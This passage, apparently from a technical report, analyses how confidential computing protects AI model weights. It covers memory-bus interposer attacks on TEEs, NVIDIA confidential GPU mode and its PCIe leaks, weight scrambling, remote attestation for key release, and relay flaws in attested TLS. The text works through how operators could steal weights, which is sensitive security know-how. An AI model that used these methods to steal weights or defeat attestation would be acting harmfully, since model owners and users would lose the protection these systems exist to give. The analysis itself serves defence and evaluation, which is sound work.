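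De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which owns the building. They list several ways an attacker could get the brief access that DDRop needs. A technician or contractor may already work among the racks. Someone could fit an interposer or swap a memory module while a server is in transit. A government could compel the provider to open the machine.

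Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain systems use TEEs to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine, and accept any machine in the world that presents a valid attestation report. Users of these systems therefore rely on protection from physical attacks on the memory bus, which the manufacturers never offered.

The vendors' argument for excluding bus attacks is reasonable for a large cloud company with guards, cameras and strict controls on who may open a server. An attacker there would need both physical access and control of the hypervisor, which different employees usually hold. The argument is much weaker when a model runs on a customer's own servers, because the customer controls both the room and the hypervisor and can take as long as it likes. The model's owner can't assume bus attacks are unlikely there just because the vendor excludes them.

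### What would stop these attacks

No firmware update can add freshness to a processor that lacks the circuits for it. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't change the encryption engine on existing processors through microcode, the updatable low-level code inside them. The available and proposed remedies differ in which attacks they address:

| Remedy | Reading repeated ciphertext | Aliased addresses | Dropped writes | Main cost |
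|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC on each line, without freshness | No effect | Some protection | Stops tampering between different keys | Storage for the MACs |
| Encryption that changes with every write | Stops it | No reliable protection | No reliable protection | Storage for version numbers |
| The same, with a MAC and a counter tree | Stops it | Detects replayed data | Detects old data | Slower memory and much more storage |
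| Authenticated link to the memory module | No effect by itself | Detects it | Detects them | New processors and modules |
| Memory inside the processor's package | No exposed bus | No exposed bus | No exposed bus | Small, fixed capacity |
| Checks at start-up | May notice a slowed bus | Finds only aliases present at start-up | No effect | Very little |

Randomised encryption would end the dictionary attacks behind WireTap and TEE.fail. It can't stop replay by itself, because the version numbers would be in the same exposed memory as the data, and a dropped write could leave both out of date. Detecting stale data requires at least one value that the attacker can't reach, such as the counters at the top of SGX's old integrity tree.

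Researchers have reduced the overhead of these trees. *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* (2016) cites a 2007 design by Rogers and colleagues that cut the slowdown from 12.1% to 1.8% on a set of test programs, and the extra storage from 33.5% to 21.5%, which is still a lot of memory on a large server. *Secure Scattered Memory* describes an alternative that splits data into pieces that reveal nothing separately, and reports that programs ran about 10% slower with its replay protection than with AES-XTS. An inference server does most of its work in the accelerator's memory, so slower system memory might affect it less than it would a database.

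A processor could also limit the tree to a small region that holds page tables, control structures and keys. Covering a few hundred megabytes would require a tree about as large as those in early SGX processors. Protecting this region should prevent both of DDRop's results on TDX, although an attacker could still replay ordinary data elsewhere in memory. Even with a complete tree, memory addresses would remain visible, as they were to Lee and colleagues, and can reveal something about what a program is doing.

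*SecDDR* (2022) proposes protecting the link between the processor and memory instead of the stored data. Each memory module would contain a chip with its own identity key, and the processor would verify that identity before using the module. The processor and module would then authenticate their traffic and keep a shared count, so a dropped write should make their counts differ. The identity check would also make it harder to swap in a modified module during shipping. But the model owner would also have to trust the memory manufacturer, and every module in the server would need such a chip.

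Start-up checks are easy to add but catch only careless attackers. Firmware could refuse to start protected virtual machines if the memory ran unusually slowly, which would have hindered WireTap because it slows the memory. But DDRop runs at full speed and can stay inactive until the machine has started. The operator may also control the firmware that performs the check, so the result helps a remote owner only if the attestation report includes it in a form the operator can't alter.

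Putting memory inside the processor's package, as AI accelerators already do, removes the sockets and exposed wires, so an attacker would have to open the package. But in-package memory holds less and cannot be expanded later. Intel's Xeon Max processors have 64 gigabytes of it, while servers routinely use a terabyte or more in modules. A machine could keep its keys and page tables in the package and use ordinary modules for everything else.

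Software can protect individual keys on servers already in use by combining each secret value with a fresh random number before storing it, so that the ciphertext changes even when the secret doesn't. Programmers would have to do this everywhere a secret reaches memory, including in every library they use, and it doesn't protect against dropped writes.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for better hardware isn't realistic, noting that the desktop version of SGX resisted these attacks but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. Some blockchain systems have begun to check where a machine is, or to accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel suggests a similar approach, in which owners use their platform certificates to show which machines they control. Such checks can help a model owner who rents from a well-guarded cloud a good deal, but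 they do little when the customer is the suspected attacker, because the machine is where it is supposed to be.

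## What does a confidential GPU protect, and what does it leave readable?

AI accelerators keep their working memory inside the chip package, so they have no memory sockets where an attacker could fit an interposer. But the weights must cross PCIe to get there, and on an unprotected machine anyone who records that link can read them. In 2020, Hu and colleagues published DeepSniffer, which inferred the arrangement of a neural network's layers, but not its weights, from traffic on the memory and PCIe buses. Zhu and colleagues recovered both in 2021 with the Hermes attack.

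Like the memory-dump attack in the first section, Hermes exploited the orderly way software lays out a model. Each PCIe packet carries an address as well as data, and Jain and colleagues explain that serving software usually sends the layers in the order the model uses them. The attacker needs no software on the server and leaves nothing in its logs. Recording equipment is also easy to get. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that engineers commonly debug new chips with PCIe analysers, which sit between the server and a card and record all traffic between them.

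NVIDIA introduced confidential mode with its Hopper generation so that such a device would record only ciphertext.

### Starting an accelerator in confidential mode

Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, worked out how an H100 starts in this mode. They combined NVIDIA's patents and open driver code with messages they intercepted between the driver and the chip. The H100 contains several small processors that manage its security, and they start in a fixed order:

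1. The Foundation Security Processor starts from read-only code, which checks NVIDIA's signature on the processor's firmware. Some servers also have a separate controller, made by Microchip, that checks the same firmware.
2. The driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, places firmware for the GPU System Processor in ordinary memory. An operator could alter it there, so the Foundation Security Processor checks the signature on the first part before running it. That part then checks the rest.
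3. The GPU System Processor takes over the management of the accelerator, and SEC2, the security processor that handles memory clearing, starts after it.
4. The driver and the GPU System Processor agree on a shared secret by Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Each side sends a public value computed from a secret number of its own, and each can combine its secret number with the other's public value to get the same result. Someone who sees only the public values can't feasibly do so.

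From the shared secret, the two sides derive 44 separate keys. Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to the copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out. The H100 has eight logical copy engines, and each uses four keys, two for ordinary programs and two for the operating system, with a different key for each direction.

The accelerator proves its identity with the device key in its fuses and signs attestation reports with a separate attestation key. It derives the attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then certifies it with the device key. Different firmware should therefore produce a different attestation key, much as Buhren and Krachenfels proposed for AMD's processors.

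Confidential mode also sets aside most of the accelerator's memory as a compute protected region, where weights and prompts stay in plaintext while the chip works on them. NVIDIA adapted the idea from a film copy-protection feature that confines decoded video to memory that only the display hardware can output. Once an arithmetic unit has used the protected region, the hardware blocks that unit from accessing any memory outside the region. The copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it on the way.

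A firewall on PCIe blocks the host from reading the region and most of the accelerator's control registers, which hold its settings and status. Another firewall, on NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA accelerators, blocks other accelerators from accessing the region.

It is still uncertain which processor switches on confidential mode and performs attestation. NVIDIA's engineers once said the Foundation Security Processor does both, while the company's patents describe SEC2 doing them. Gu and colleagues think which one does this makes no difference to security, because a model owner has to trust both processors anyway.

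### Encryption that changes with every message

Traffic on the link uses AES-GCM, a way of using the AES cipher that also detects tampering. For each 16-byte block of a message,

ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ AES_K(IV ‖ block number)

where K is the secret key and IV is the initialisation vector, a 96-bit number that changes with every message. If the driver sends the same weights twice, the IV is different the second time, and so is the ciphertext. The dictionary attacks that broke the encryption of system memory don't work here, because there is no repeated ciphertext to look up.

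Each message also carries an authentication tag, a kind of MAC, that lets the receiver detect if an attacker has altered the ciphertext. The receiver derives the IV from its own count of messages, so a replayed message, which was encrypted under an earlier IV, also fails the tag check.

System memory can't easily use the same method. Messages on a link arrive in order, so each end needs only one counter for each channel and direction, but a processor reads memory in any order, so it would need the version numbers and counter tree that Intel dropped from its servers.

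AES-GCM has a serious weakness if a sender ever uses the same key and IV for two messages. The AES output is then the same for both and cancels out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If two messages are encrypted with the same key and IV, an eavesdropper who knows one can calculate the other. The machine must therefore change the key before it runs out of IVs. An IV has 2⁹⁶ possible values, enough for a billion messages a second for 2.5 trillion years. But NVIDIA (2025) warns in its August release notes that the H100 can run out of IVs, which suggests that only part of each IV is used to count messages. When the IVs run out, transfers fail and the application crashes, which is much safer than reusing an IV.

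Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces the key automatically. The release notes from the same month list two exceptions, Blackwell accelerators and the mode that joins eight Hopper accelerators. In the Hopper mode, getting new keys requires shutting down the virtual machine and starting it again.

Replacing the session key also helps against an operator who records the encrypted weights on the link and steals the key later. If the machine replaced the key just after loading the weights, and destroyed both the old key and the shared secret it was derived from, the operator couldn't decrypt the recording.

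The link's protection therefore depends on the protection of the virtual machine at one end. The driver's copies of the session keys are in system memory, under the deterministic encryption that DDRop and TEE.fail exploited.

### Bounce buffers and the planned direct link

Every transfer between the virtual machine and the accelerator passes through a bounce buffer, which requires an extra copy and a lot of encryption by the processor. Asad and Grunseid found that each accelerator's transfers use only about one processor core for encryption. Adding threads didn't help, and with 16 threads the transfer rate into the accelerator fell by almost half.

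Two industry standards would remove the buffer. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) puts encryption circuits at each end of the PCIe link. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) defines how a virtual machine checks a device and admits it to the virtual machine's TEE. The accelerator could then read the virtual machine's private memory directly, and the link hardware would encrypt everything in transit. But a compromised accelerator could do more damage, because it could reach data the virtual machine now keeps from it.

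The processor, the accelerator, its firmware, the driver and any PCIe switch in between must all support these standards. Hopper supports only bounce buffers. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the direct link as an option for Blackwell, but elsewhere in the same white paper they call it a future alternative. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list only bounce-buffer modes, and Asad and Grunseid's Blackwell server was still using them in June 2026. A model owner should therefore assume that a machine uses bounce buffers unless its supplier can demonstrate otherwise.

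### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues tested the PCIe firewall as a hostile administrator would. They read the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on. With it off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value, and most of the rest returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and only 1,042 locations still returned a nonzero value.

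The zeros also hide the layout of the registers, because an attacker can't tell a blocked register from an empty address. NVIDIA leaves some registers readable so operators can manage the card, but it doesn't publish what most of them do. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain the 1,042 exceptions. They tested only reading, so their results don't show which registers a host can change.

The researchers then traced the routes by which data crosses PCIe while a program runs:

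| Traffic | What the host can learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Contents are encrypted, but queue positions, sequence numbers and sizes are readable |
| Small memory transfers through that processor | Contents are encrypted, but timing hints at the size |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents are encrypted, but the host can see when a fault occurs |
| Automatic movement of data between system and accelerator memory | Most of it is encrypted, but some of SEC2's command queues and completion signals have no protection |
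| Commands to clear memory | Commands are signed but readable, and completion signals have no protection |
| Application data, including weights | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The driver encrypts each command in the command queue but leaves the surrounding bookkeeping in plaintext. This includes a table with the address of every page in the queue, so a host administrator who reads it can locate the whole queue. The administrator can then see when the driver sends commands and how large they are. Changing the markers for the next item to read or write might also make the accelerator skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues consider this a possible partial loss of integrity, but they didn't use it to read weights or prompts.

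They also timed 4,394 memory transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of up to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer could use this difference to estimate how much data the driver is moving, though not what it contains. They propose encrypting the bookkeeping and either making the timing constant or adding random delays.

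The last row of the table matters most to a model owner. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, but not of the firmware or the main CUDA libraries, which send weights and programs to the GPU. Gu and colleagues could see that these libraries collect encryption keys but not how the libraries use them, so they could only describe what a secure design would have to do.

Asad and Grunseid found indirect evidence that NVIDIA's software encrypts bulk data sent from the accelerator to the processor. While an accelerator sent back 8.25 gigabytes of data, they counted 17,505 calls to the processor's decryption library, which decrypted 8.44 gigabytes. This doesn't rule out a mistake in how the software chooses keys or handles smaller messages, which would take an audit of the code to find.

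The H100 findings come from tests of driver versions 550 and 570 on a single GPU, because the test server didn't support confidential mode across multiple GPUs. Gu and colleagues reported the findings to NVIDIA, so later drivers may leak less.

### Is the accelerator's own memory encrypted?

The H100 doesn't encrypt its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). NVIDIA regards memory inside the package as safe from common physical tools such as interposers.

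None of the conflicting accounts of whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt HBM offers good evidence. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites no source for its claim that the B100 does, and at the time no cloud company offered a B100 in confidential mode to test. Jain and colleagues claim the opposite, but they cite Gu and colleagues, who examined only the H100. Asad and Grunseid say the weights in the B200's memory are encrypted, but their list of places where confidential mode adds encryption includes PCIe copies, commands and NVLink, not HBM.

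NVIDIA's own documents don't settle the question either. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". That could mean HBM encryption, but the sentence also covers Hopper, which leaves HBM in plaintext, so it is probably just loose wording.

A better clue is in NVIDIA's release notes, where NVIDIA states that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic to its external memory. That card's memory chips are on the circuit board, where someone could tap the wires. The entry for the B200, which uses HBM, has no such statement. Most likely, NVIDIA encrypts Blackwell memory where it is exposed on the board and relies on the package to protect HBM. But a missing statement is weak evidence, and the B200 could still encrypt its HBM.

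HBM encryption is also unconfirmed for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Jain and colleagues mention Rubin only to say how many accelerators a protected system can include. Until NVIDIA clearly states whether a particular product encrypts its HBM, the cautious assumption is that data there is stored in plaintext.

Encrypted HBM would stop someone who taps the connections inside the package, and would make emergency erasure much faster. But it wouldn't stop an attacker who got past the access controls, because the memory controller would decrypt the weights for the attacker, just as it would during inference.

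### Traffic between accelerators

A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so several share the work and exchange intermediate results over NVLink. These results depend on the users' prompts and the model's weights, so an eavesdropper could learn something about the prompts, and enough recordings might help them estimate parts of the model.

Protection for this traffic has changed from one generation to the next:

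| Generation | NVLink in confidential mode | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Not encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell | Encrypted, for up to eight accelerators | Sources conflict |
| Rubin | Protection reportedly covers a whole rack | Unconfirmed |

On Hopper, NVIDIA keeps other customers off the links between accelerators by assigning the whole server, including all eight accelerators and the four switches that connect them, to a single confidential virtual machine. This does not stop an operator from tapping the links by attaching equipment to the board, although such a tap would be hard to build because each NVLink wire carries data many times faster than a DDR5 wire.

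Blackwell's NVLink encryption took time to become usable. In August 2025, NVIDIA's software still limited each Blackwell virtual machine to one GPU, a restriction NVIDIA called temporary. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models across eight B200s with encrypted NVLink connections.

Jain and colleagues describe NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 as the largest protected system, with NVLink connecting accelerators across a full rack. They also write that NVLink traffic within a protected system is encrypted, but this is not strong evidence about Rubin, because they say the same of Hopper and NVIDIA's documents contradict that. In either case, traffic that leaves the rack over an ordinary network needs separate encryption.

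### Which physical attacks NVIDIA promises to resist

In their NVIDIA white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as one of the company's main goals, and explain that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory should not be able to leak data or code. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" without defining them. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes all physical attacks, so an owner who relied on the white paper could be counting on protection that NVIDIA disclaims elsewhere.

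NVIDIA can largely keep the PCIe part of the promise because it designs the accelerator and the driver at the two ends of the link. For DDR memory, it depends on Intel and AMD, and neither promises to stop interposer attacks on that memory. NVIDIA's white paper appeared in August 2025, two months before WireTap and Battering RAM, the first of the recent attacks of this kind. Even if an accelerator works as designed, its weights can come from a virtual machine whose memory the operator can read.

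The exclusion of sophisticated attacks presumably covers opening the package to tap HBM, which Gu and colleagues also exclude.

### What confidential mode costs

A model owner may have to persuade customers to accept slower or more expensive inference, so the overhead affects how widely the protection is used. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on a rented H100. Asad and Grunseid took more detailed measurements on B200s, running the same models on the same server with confidential mode on and off. Inference lost about 1–3% of its throughput with well-configured software, but could lose 30–40% with standard software.

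Most of the difference came from how often the processor and accelerator communicate. An inference program gives the accelerator its work as a series of kernels, and confidential mode raised the time to submit one from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. The added time for each step, in which the model produces one more token (a word or part of a word) for every request in a batch, is roughly

number of submissions × 12 microseconds

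In one test, the program made about 185 submissions per step, which works out to about 2.2 milliseconds of added time. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds on a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds, so output fell by a third. Programs can avoid most of this delay by recording a long series of kernels once and submitting it as a single unit. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

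The other large slowdown came from waiting. After each step, the accelerator sends the new tokens back to the processor, and it normally starts the next step during the copy. In confidential mode, standard software made the accelerator wait for the copy to finish, which reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's throughput by 34–39%. With a patch that moved the copying to a separate thread, a 72-billion-parameter model lost a median of 1.2% of its throughput across ten workloads, and 6.5% in the worst one.

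NVLink encryption slows communication between accelerators, and software can reduce the traffic but can't remove the overhead. Encryption cut bandwidth between accelerators by 10–18%, and small messages took about four times as long to arrive. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four accelerators and about 3% on eight, where communication made up more of the work. The loss reached 14% when answers were very short. Training, which exchanges much more data, lost 10–13%.

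Confidential mode slows loading far more, but loading happens only once per session. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, data moved into the accelerator at 3.5 gigabytes per second with confidential mode on and 51.6 with it off. At those rates, eight accelerators would take about 36 seconds instead of 2.4 to load the terabyte of weights from the earlier example, and the machine would need the model key for that much longer. The earlier estimate of 13 seconds used the 10 gigabytes per second that another of their tests measured in confidential mode.

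Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and their results come from one server. They write that NVIDIA reports similarly low overheads, but NVIDIA isn't a neutral source either. The 30–40% losses still matter, because an operator who sees them may ask the owner to turn confidential mode off even though better software would solve the problem.

### Scrambling the layout of the weights

Encryption stops at the accelerator's memory, so Jain and colleagues tried to make a stolen copy of that memory harder to use. Their software, CloakLM, changes where serving programs put the weights. It needs about 300 lines of code and no new hardware, and it works in three ways:

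- It loads the layers in random order, so traffic on the link no longer follows the structure of the model.
- It scatters the weights over memory in two-megabyte pages, and can move the pages again while the model runs.
- It fills idle PCIe capacity with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying memory over the link.

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of memory laid out in continuous stretches fell from 91% to about 2%. The reconstruction had previously recovered 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in eight hours, but it now failed on anything larger than 64 megabytes in the same time. In the emulated Hermes attack, the stolen model's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing between two classes. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte,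 but inference was no slower.

CloakLM leaves the weights within each memory page readable. If each weight takes two bytes, a two-megabyte page holds about a million of them in their original order. An 8-billion-parameter model fills about 8,000 such pages, and an attacker has to work out the order of the pages. The attack in the tests grouped neighbouring pages and tried different orders until the model gave a known answer. A better method might compare patterns in the numbers. If the secret model is a modified version of a public one, the attacker might be able to match each page to the public copy.

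CloakLM's main limitation is that it trusts the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers. Anyone who controls them can read the table that records where each page went and put the pages back in order. On a customer's own server, that person may be the operator the model's owner is trying to keep out. Running CloakLM inside a confidential virtual machine would hide the table from the host, and the scrambling would then slow down someone who managed to read HBM directly. Jain and colleagues recommend using the two together, but they tested CloakLM on L40S accelerators, which don't support confidential mode.

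### Accelerators from AMD, Google and Amazon

In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described NVIDIA's TEE as the only accelerator TEE entering large-scale use. AMD's SEV-TIO processor feature is designed to let a confidential virtual machine use a device directly, but the accelerator has to support it too. The mode AMD introduced after LeftoverLocals keeps users' data separate but doesn't protect it from the operator. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium accelerators run mainly in those companies' own data centres. Google uses its Titan security chips to check firmware, and Amazon designed its Nitro system so that its staff can't log in to customers' machines. These can be strong protections, but the same company designs the chip, writes the firmware and runs the data centre, so a model owner who distrusts that company has no separate manufacturer to vouch for the machine.

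## What does remote attestation prove before a key is released?

When one company makes the processor and another runs the server, the manufacturer can vouch for a machine that the model owner never sees. At key release, the owner's key service checks the manufacturer's evidence and hands over the key that decrypts the weights. This step matters more than any later check because the owner can't take back weights that a machine has already decrypted.

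### One release, from delivery to decryption

NVIDIA's reference architecture for proprietary models on customers' servers uses components from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, and Fortanix, which sells key-management software. On a server with an Intel or AMD processor and NVIDIA accelerators, a release works roughly like this:

1. The model provider encrypts the weights, prepares a virtual machine image with the software that will run them, and writes a release policy that lists the approved measurements. The customer receives the encrypted weights and the image.
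2. The customer's staff start the confidential virtual machine. The processor hashes its initial contents to produce the launch measurement.
3. Software inside the virtual machine creates a key pair and asks the key service for a nonce, which here means a random number that the service uses only once.
4. The virtual machine requests a report from the processor and supplies a hash of the nonce and its new public key. The processor copies this hash into a field called the report data, adds the measurements, firmware versions and debug setting, and signs the result.
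5. The virtual machine collects a signed report from each accelerator, which covers its firmware and whether confidential mode is on.
6. The key service checks each signature and follows the chain of certificates from the attestation key to a root key that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA publishes. It also checks that none of these certificates is on the manufacturer's revocation list, a signed list of certificates that are no longer valid.
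7. The service hashes its nonce together with the public key it has received, and checks that the result matches the report data. It then compares the measurements, versions and settings with its reference values, the results it expects from an approved machine.
8. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model key under the virtual machine's public key and sends it. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads them onto the accelerators.

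If an operator submits yesterday's report, it fails at the seventh step because its report data was computed from an old nonce. Substituting the operator's own public key also fails, because the hash in the report data no longer matches.

The customer may also want evidence, since its private data will pass through software the model provider wrote. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes mutual attestation, in which the provider checks the machine before releasing the key, and the customer checks that the machine runs the agreed model and code before sending any data.

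### Who relies on whom

NVIDIA divides the work among several parties so that none of them needs full access to everything:

| Party | What the others rely on it to do | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Define the approved software and the release policy | Access to the customer's systems, stored data or logs |
| Customer, as owner of the data | Decide which data enters and what the logs keep | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
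| Platform operator | Launch the virtual machine correctly and keep it running | Unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Provide correct attestation tools and patches | Model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | Apply the policy correctly and keep an audit trail | Control of the host machine, by default |

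The key-release authority has the most power over the weights. Anyone who can edit its reference values can add the measurement of a program that copies the weights to disk, and the authority will then send that program the key. NVIDIA's design does not protect against a compromised administrator of the authority, so a model owner has good reason to run the authority itself or require two people to approve every change.

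NVIDIA's threat model excludes side channels, physical attacks, malicious images supplied by the model provider, vulnerable inference code and applications that log users' data. Excluding physical attacks is awkward in a design meant for customers' own premises, because the platform operator is best placed to open the server.

### What a valid report establishes

If every check passes, the key service knows that a private key certified by the manufacturer signed a message containing these measurements, versions and settings and this report data. The owner wants to conclude something stronger, which is that the approved software is running inside a TEE and that nobody else can use the key it is about to receive. That conclusion needs three assumptions:

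- The attestation key has never left the chip. TEE.fail broke this one.
- The hardware recorded the measurement correctly and nobody has changed it since. DDRop broke this one.
- The software in the virtual machine has kept its own private key secret.

Even if all three hold, the attestation report doesn't show where the machine is or who has physical access to it. A server in a guarded data centre and an identical server on a workbench produce equally valid reports.

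A measurement also doesn't show that the software it identifies is secure. If the approved inference program has a bug that lets a user read its memory, its measurement will still match the one the owner approved. The measurement may also leave out settings or files that affect the program's behaviour. *SinClave* (2023) describes an attack in which an adversary gets a user's secrets by misusing an enclave that the user trusts. Such attacks are possible when the operator can start another copy of an approved program and change these unmeasured settings or files.

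The nonce shows that the machine signed the report recently, but not that its state has stayed the same since. Repeating attestation every hour limits how long some changes can go unnoticed. It doesn't help if a change doesn't appear in the report, or if an attacker copies the weights before the next attestation.

### Honest machines that fail

Wrong reference values can also make the key service reject a genuine machine. An NVIDIA advisory describes Hopper accelerators with a faulty channel in their high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently switch off the channel by programming fuses, so the customer doesn't have to return the card. But the repair changes the card's physical measurements, and drivers older than version r550.127.05 didn't recognise the new values. With those drivers, repaired cards failed attestation with a measurement mismatch, although nobody had tampered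 with them.

NVIDIA's remedy is a newer driver. Until customers install it, NVIDIA suggests showing its advisory to security teams to confirm that a known hardware change caused the failure. This is sensible for an honest customer, but a hostile operator could offer the same explanation for a real mismatch. The owner should keep withholding the key until the machine passes attestation with the corrected driver, even though this means some downtime for an honest customer.

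False alarms like this one may also tempt the key service's administrators to temporarily accept any measurement when a customer's service is down and the usual cause is a harmless repair.

### Diversion to another machine

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins each connection with a handshake in which the two ends agree on keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the client can check the server's hardware and software before sending it a secret such as a model key. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes Intel's version, which puts the report inside the certificate, so existing TLS libraries need no changes.

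*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's method and a similar proposal for an internet standard. Both send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client learns that the server has genuine hardware and approved software, but can no longer be sure which server it has reached. An attacker who controls the network can divert the connection to a different machine that passes the same checks.

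Suppose a model owner wants to send a key to a bank's server. An attacker could divert the connection to an identical server in a workshop that already has an interposer installed. That server's attestation report would be genuine, so the owner would release the key to it.

Keeping the ordinary certificate and checking it alongside the attestation report fixes this only if both belong to the same endpoint, as *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) warns.

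### Relaying a genuine report

In a relay attack, the client connects to the attacker's machine, and the attacker passes off a report from a genuine machine as its own. To prevent this, the report has to be tied to the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, express the requirement as a rule. If a client accepts evidence *e* on a connection with secret *x*, and a genuine machine produced *e* on a connection with secret *y*, then

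x = y

In a relay attack, the client shares *x* with the attacker, the genuine machine has a different secret *y*, and the rule fails.

The researchers tested seven ways of tying the two together, using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Four of the methods put a single value in the report data:

- a random number from the TLS handshake
- a random number that the client sends specially for attestation
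- an "early exporter", which both ends calculate from the client's first message
- the server's public key

The other three combined the attestation number with the early exporter, with the public key, or with both. None of the seven prevented relaying.

Including a random number in the attestation report doesn't prove that the client is connected to the machine that produced the report, because an attacker can forward the number to a genuine machine and return the resulting report. Including the server's public key is better, since the attacker would also need the matching private key. But if the private key leaks, the attacker can complete the handshake with the client and present the genuine machine's report.

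The underlying problem is that the server sends its report too early. TLS encrypts a client's secrets with an application key that depends on the handshake messages up to and including the server's last one. In all seven designs, the server sends its report before that last message, so the report can't include anything derived from the finished handshake. The researchers conclude that a report sent during the handshake can at best be tied to the keys that protect the handshake itself, not to the application key.

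Sending the attestation report after the handshake lets the client detect an attacker in the middle. The client and the machine can then each calculate a fresh value from their shared secret, and the machine puts that value in its report data. An attacker in the middle has two connections with two different secrets, so the value in the genuine machine's report doesn't match the one the client calculated.

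### How serious is the relay flaw?

Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines, was the first product with an entry for the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The entry, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and states that the attacker needs the temporary private key from the handshake.

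This condition is the main point of disagreement. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) argues that tying a report to the handshake's public key works as long as the private key stays inside the virtual machine. If an attacker substitutes another key, it won't match the one in the report, and an attacker who only forwards the encrypted traffic can't read it. *TEE Anchor* likewise treats relaying as a weakness of designs that tie the report only to a random number.

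Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) counter that a report can't show that only one machine has the private key. Their working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is titled *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* and gives several ways another machine could get the key. Software might leak it, a cloned virtual machine might generate the same key again, or the random numbers used to create it might be predictable. They point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, in which some forms of an instruction that generates random numbers could return poor values but still report success.

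Each side is right about a different kind of attacker. Someone who can continuously read the virtual machine's memory will get the model key when it arrives, so they have little need for a relay. The flaw matters more when the handshake key leaks once, or when an administrator creates it outside the virtual machine and installs it on several servers. An attacker with that key can then impersonate a protected machine without breaking into it again.

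The formal proofs cover connections in which the attested machine is the server. In many key-release systems, the virtual machine contacts the key service as the client, and the researchers make no claims about that arrangement. Encrypting the model key under a public key named in the report, as in step eight of the walkthrough, stops an attacker who only relays messages. This protection depends on the virtual machine keeping the matching private key secret.

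### Affected products and the IETF's response

The same researchers list Edgeless Systems' Contrast, several Privasys libraries, a Meta system and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, as vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* identifies the Meta system as Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp. The consortium archived its prototype in July 2026. In September, Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake, and the researchers reported that Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable.

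Some verifiers had simpler faults, ordinary programming errors that let a machine pass attestation without any attack on the hardware. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that on AMD machines its software could accept a report whose report data was empty or missing, so the report wasn't tied to anything. The same month, Edgeless Systems disclosed that the policies Contrast generated didn't detect every substituted software image. Each company rated its flaw critical.

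Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, warned the IETF by May 2025 that a proposed standard for attested TLS broke server authentication. The proposal's authors withdrew it in July 2026. The IETF has set up a working group, SEAT, to develop a replacement. Sardar (2026), who argued for creating the group, describes it as the first in the IETF's history with formal analysis in its charter. The group is discussing designs that attest after the handshake and one that attests both during and after it.

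Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines about a broken trust mechanism, because the researchers broke a particular protocol construction and not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software and has an interest in this view, but the distinction is correct. A company can fix its protocol with a software update, but it can't fix a processor flaw that way.

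### Fabricked

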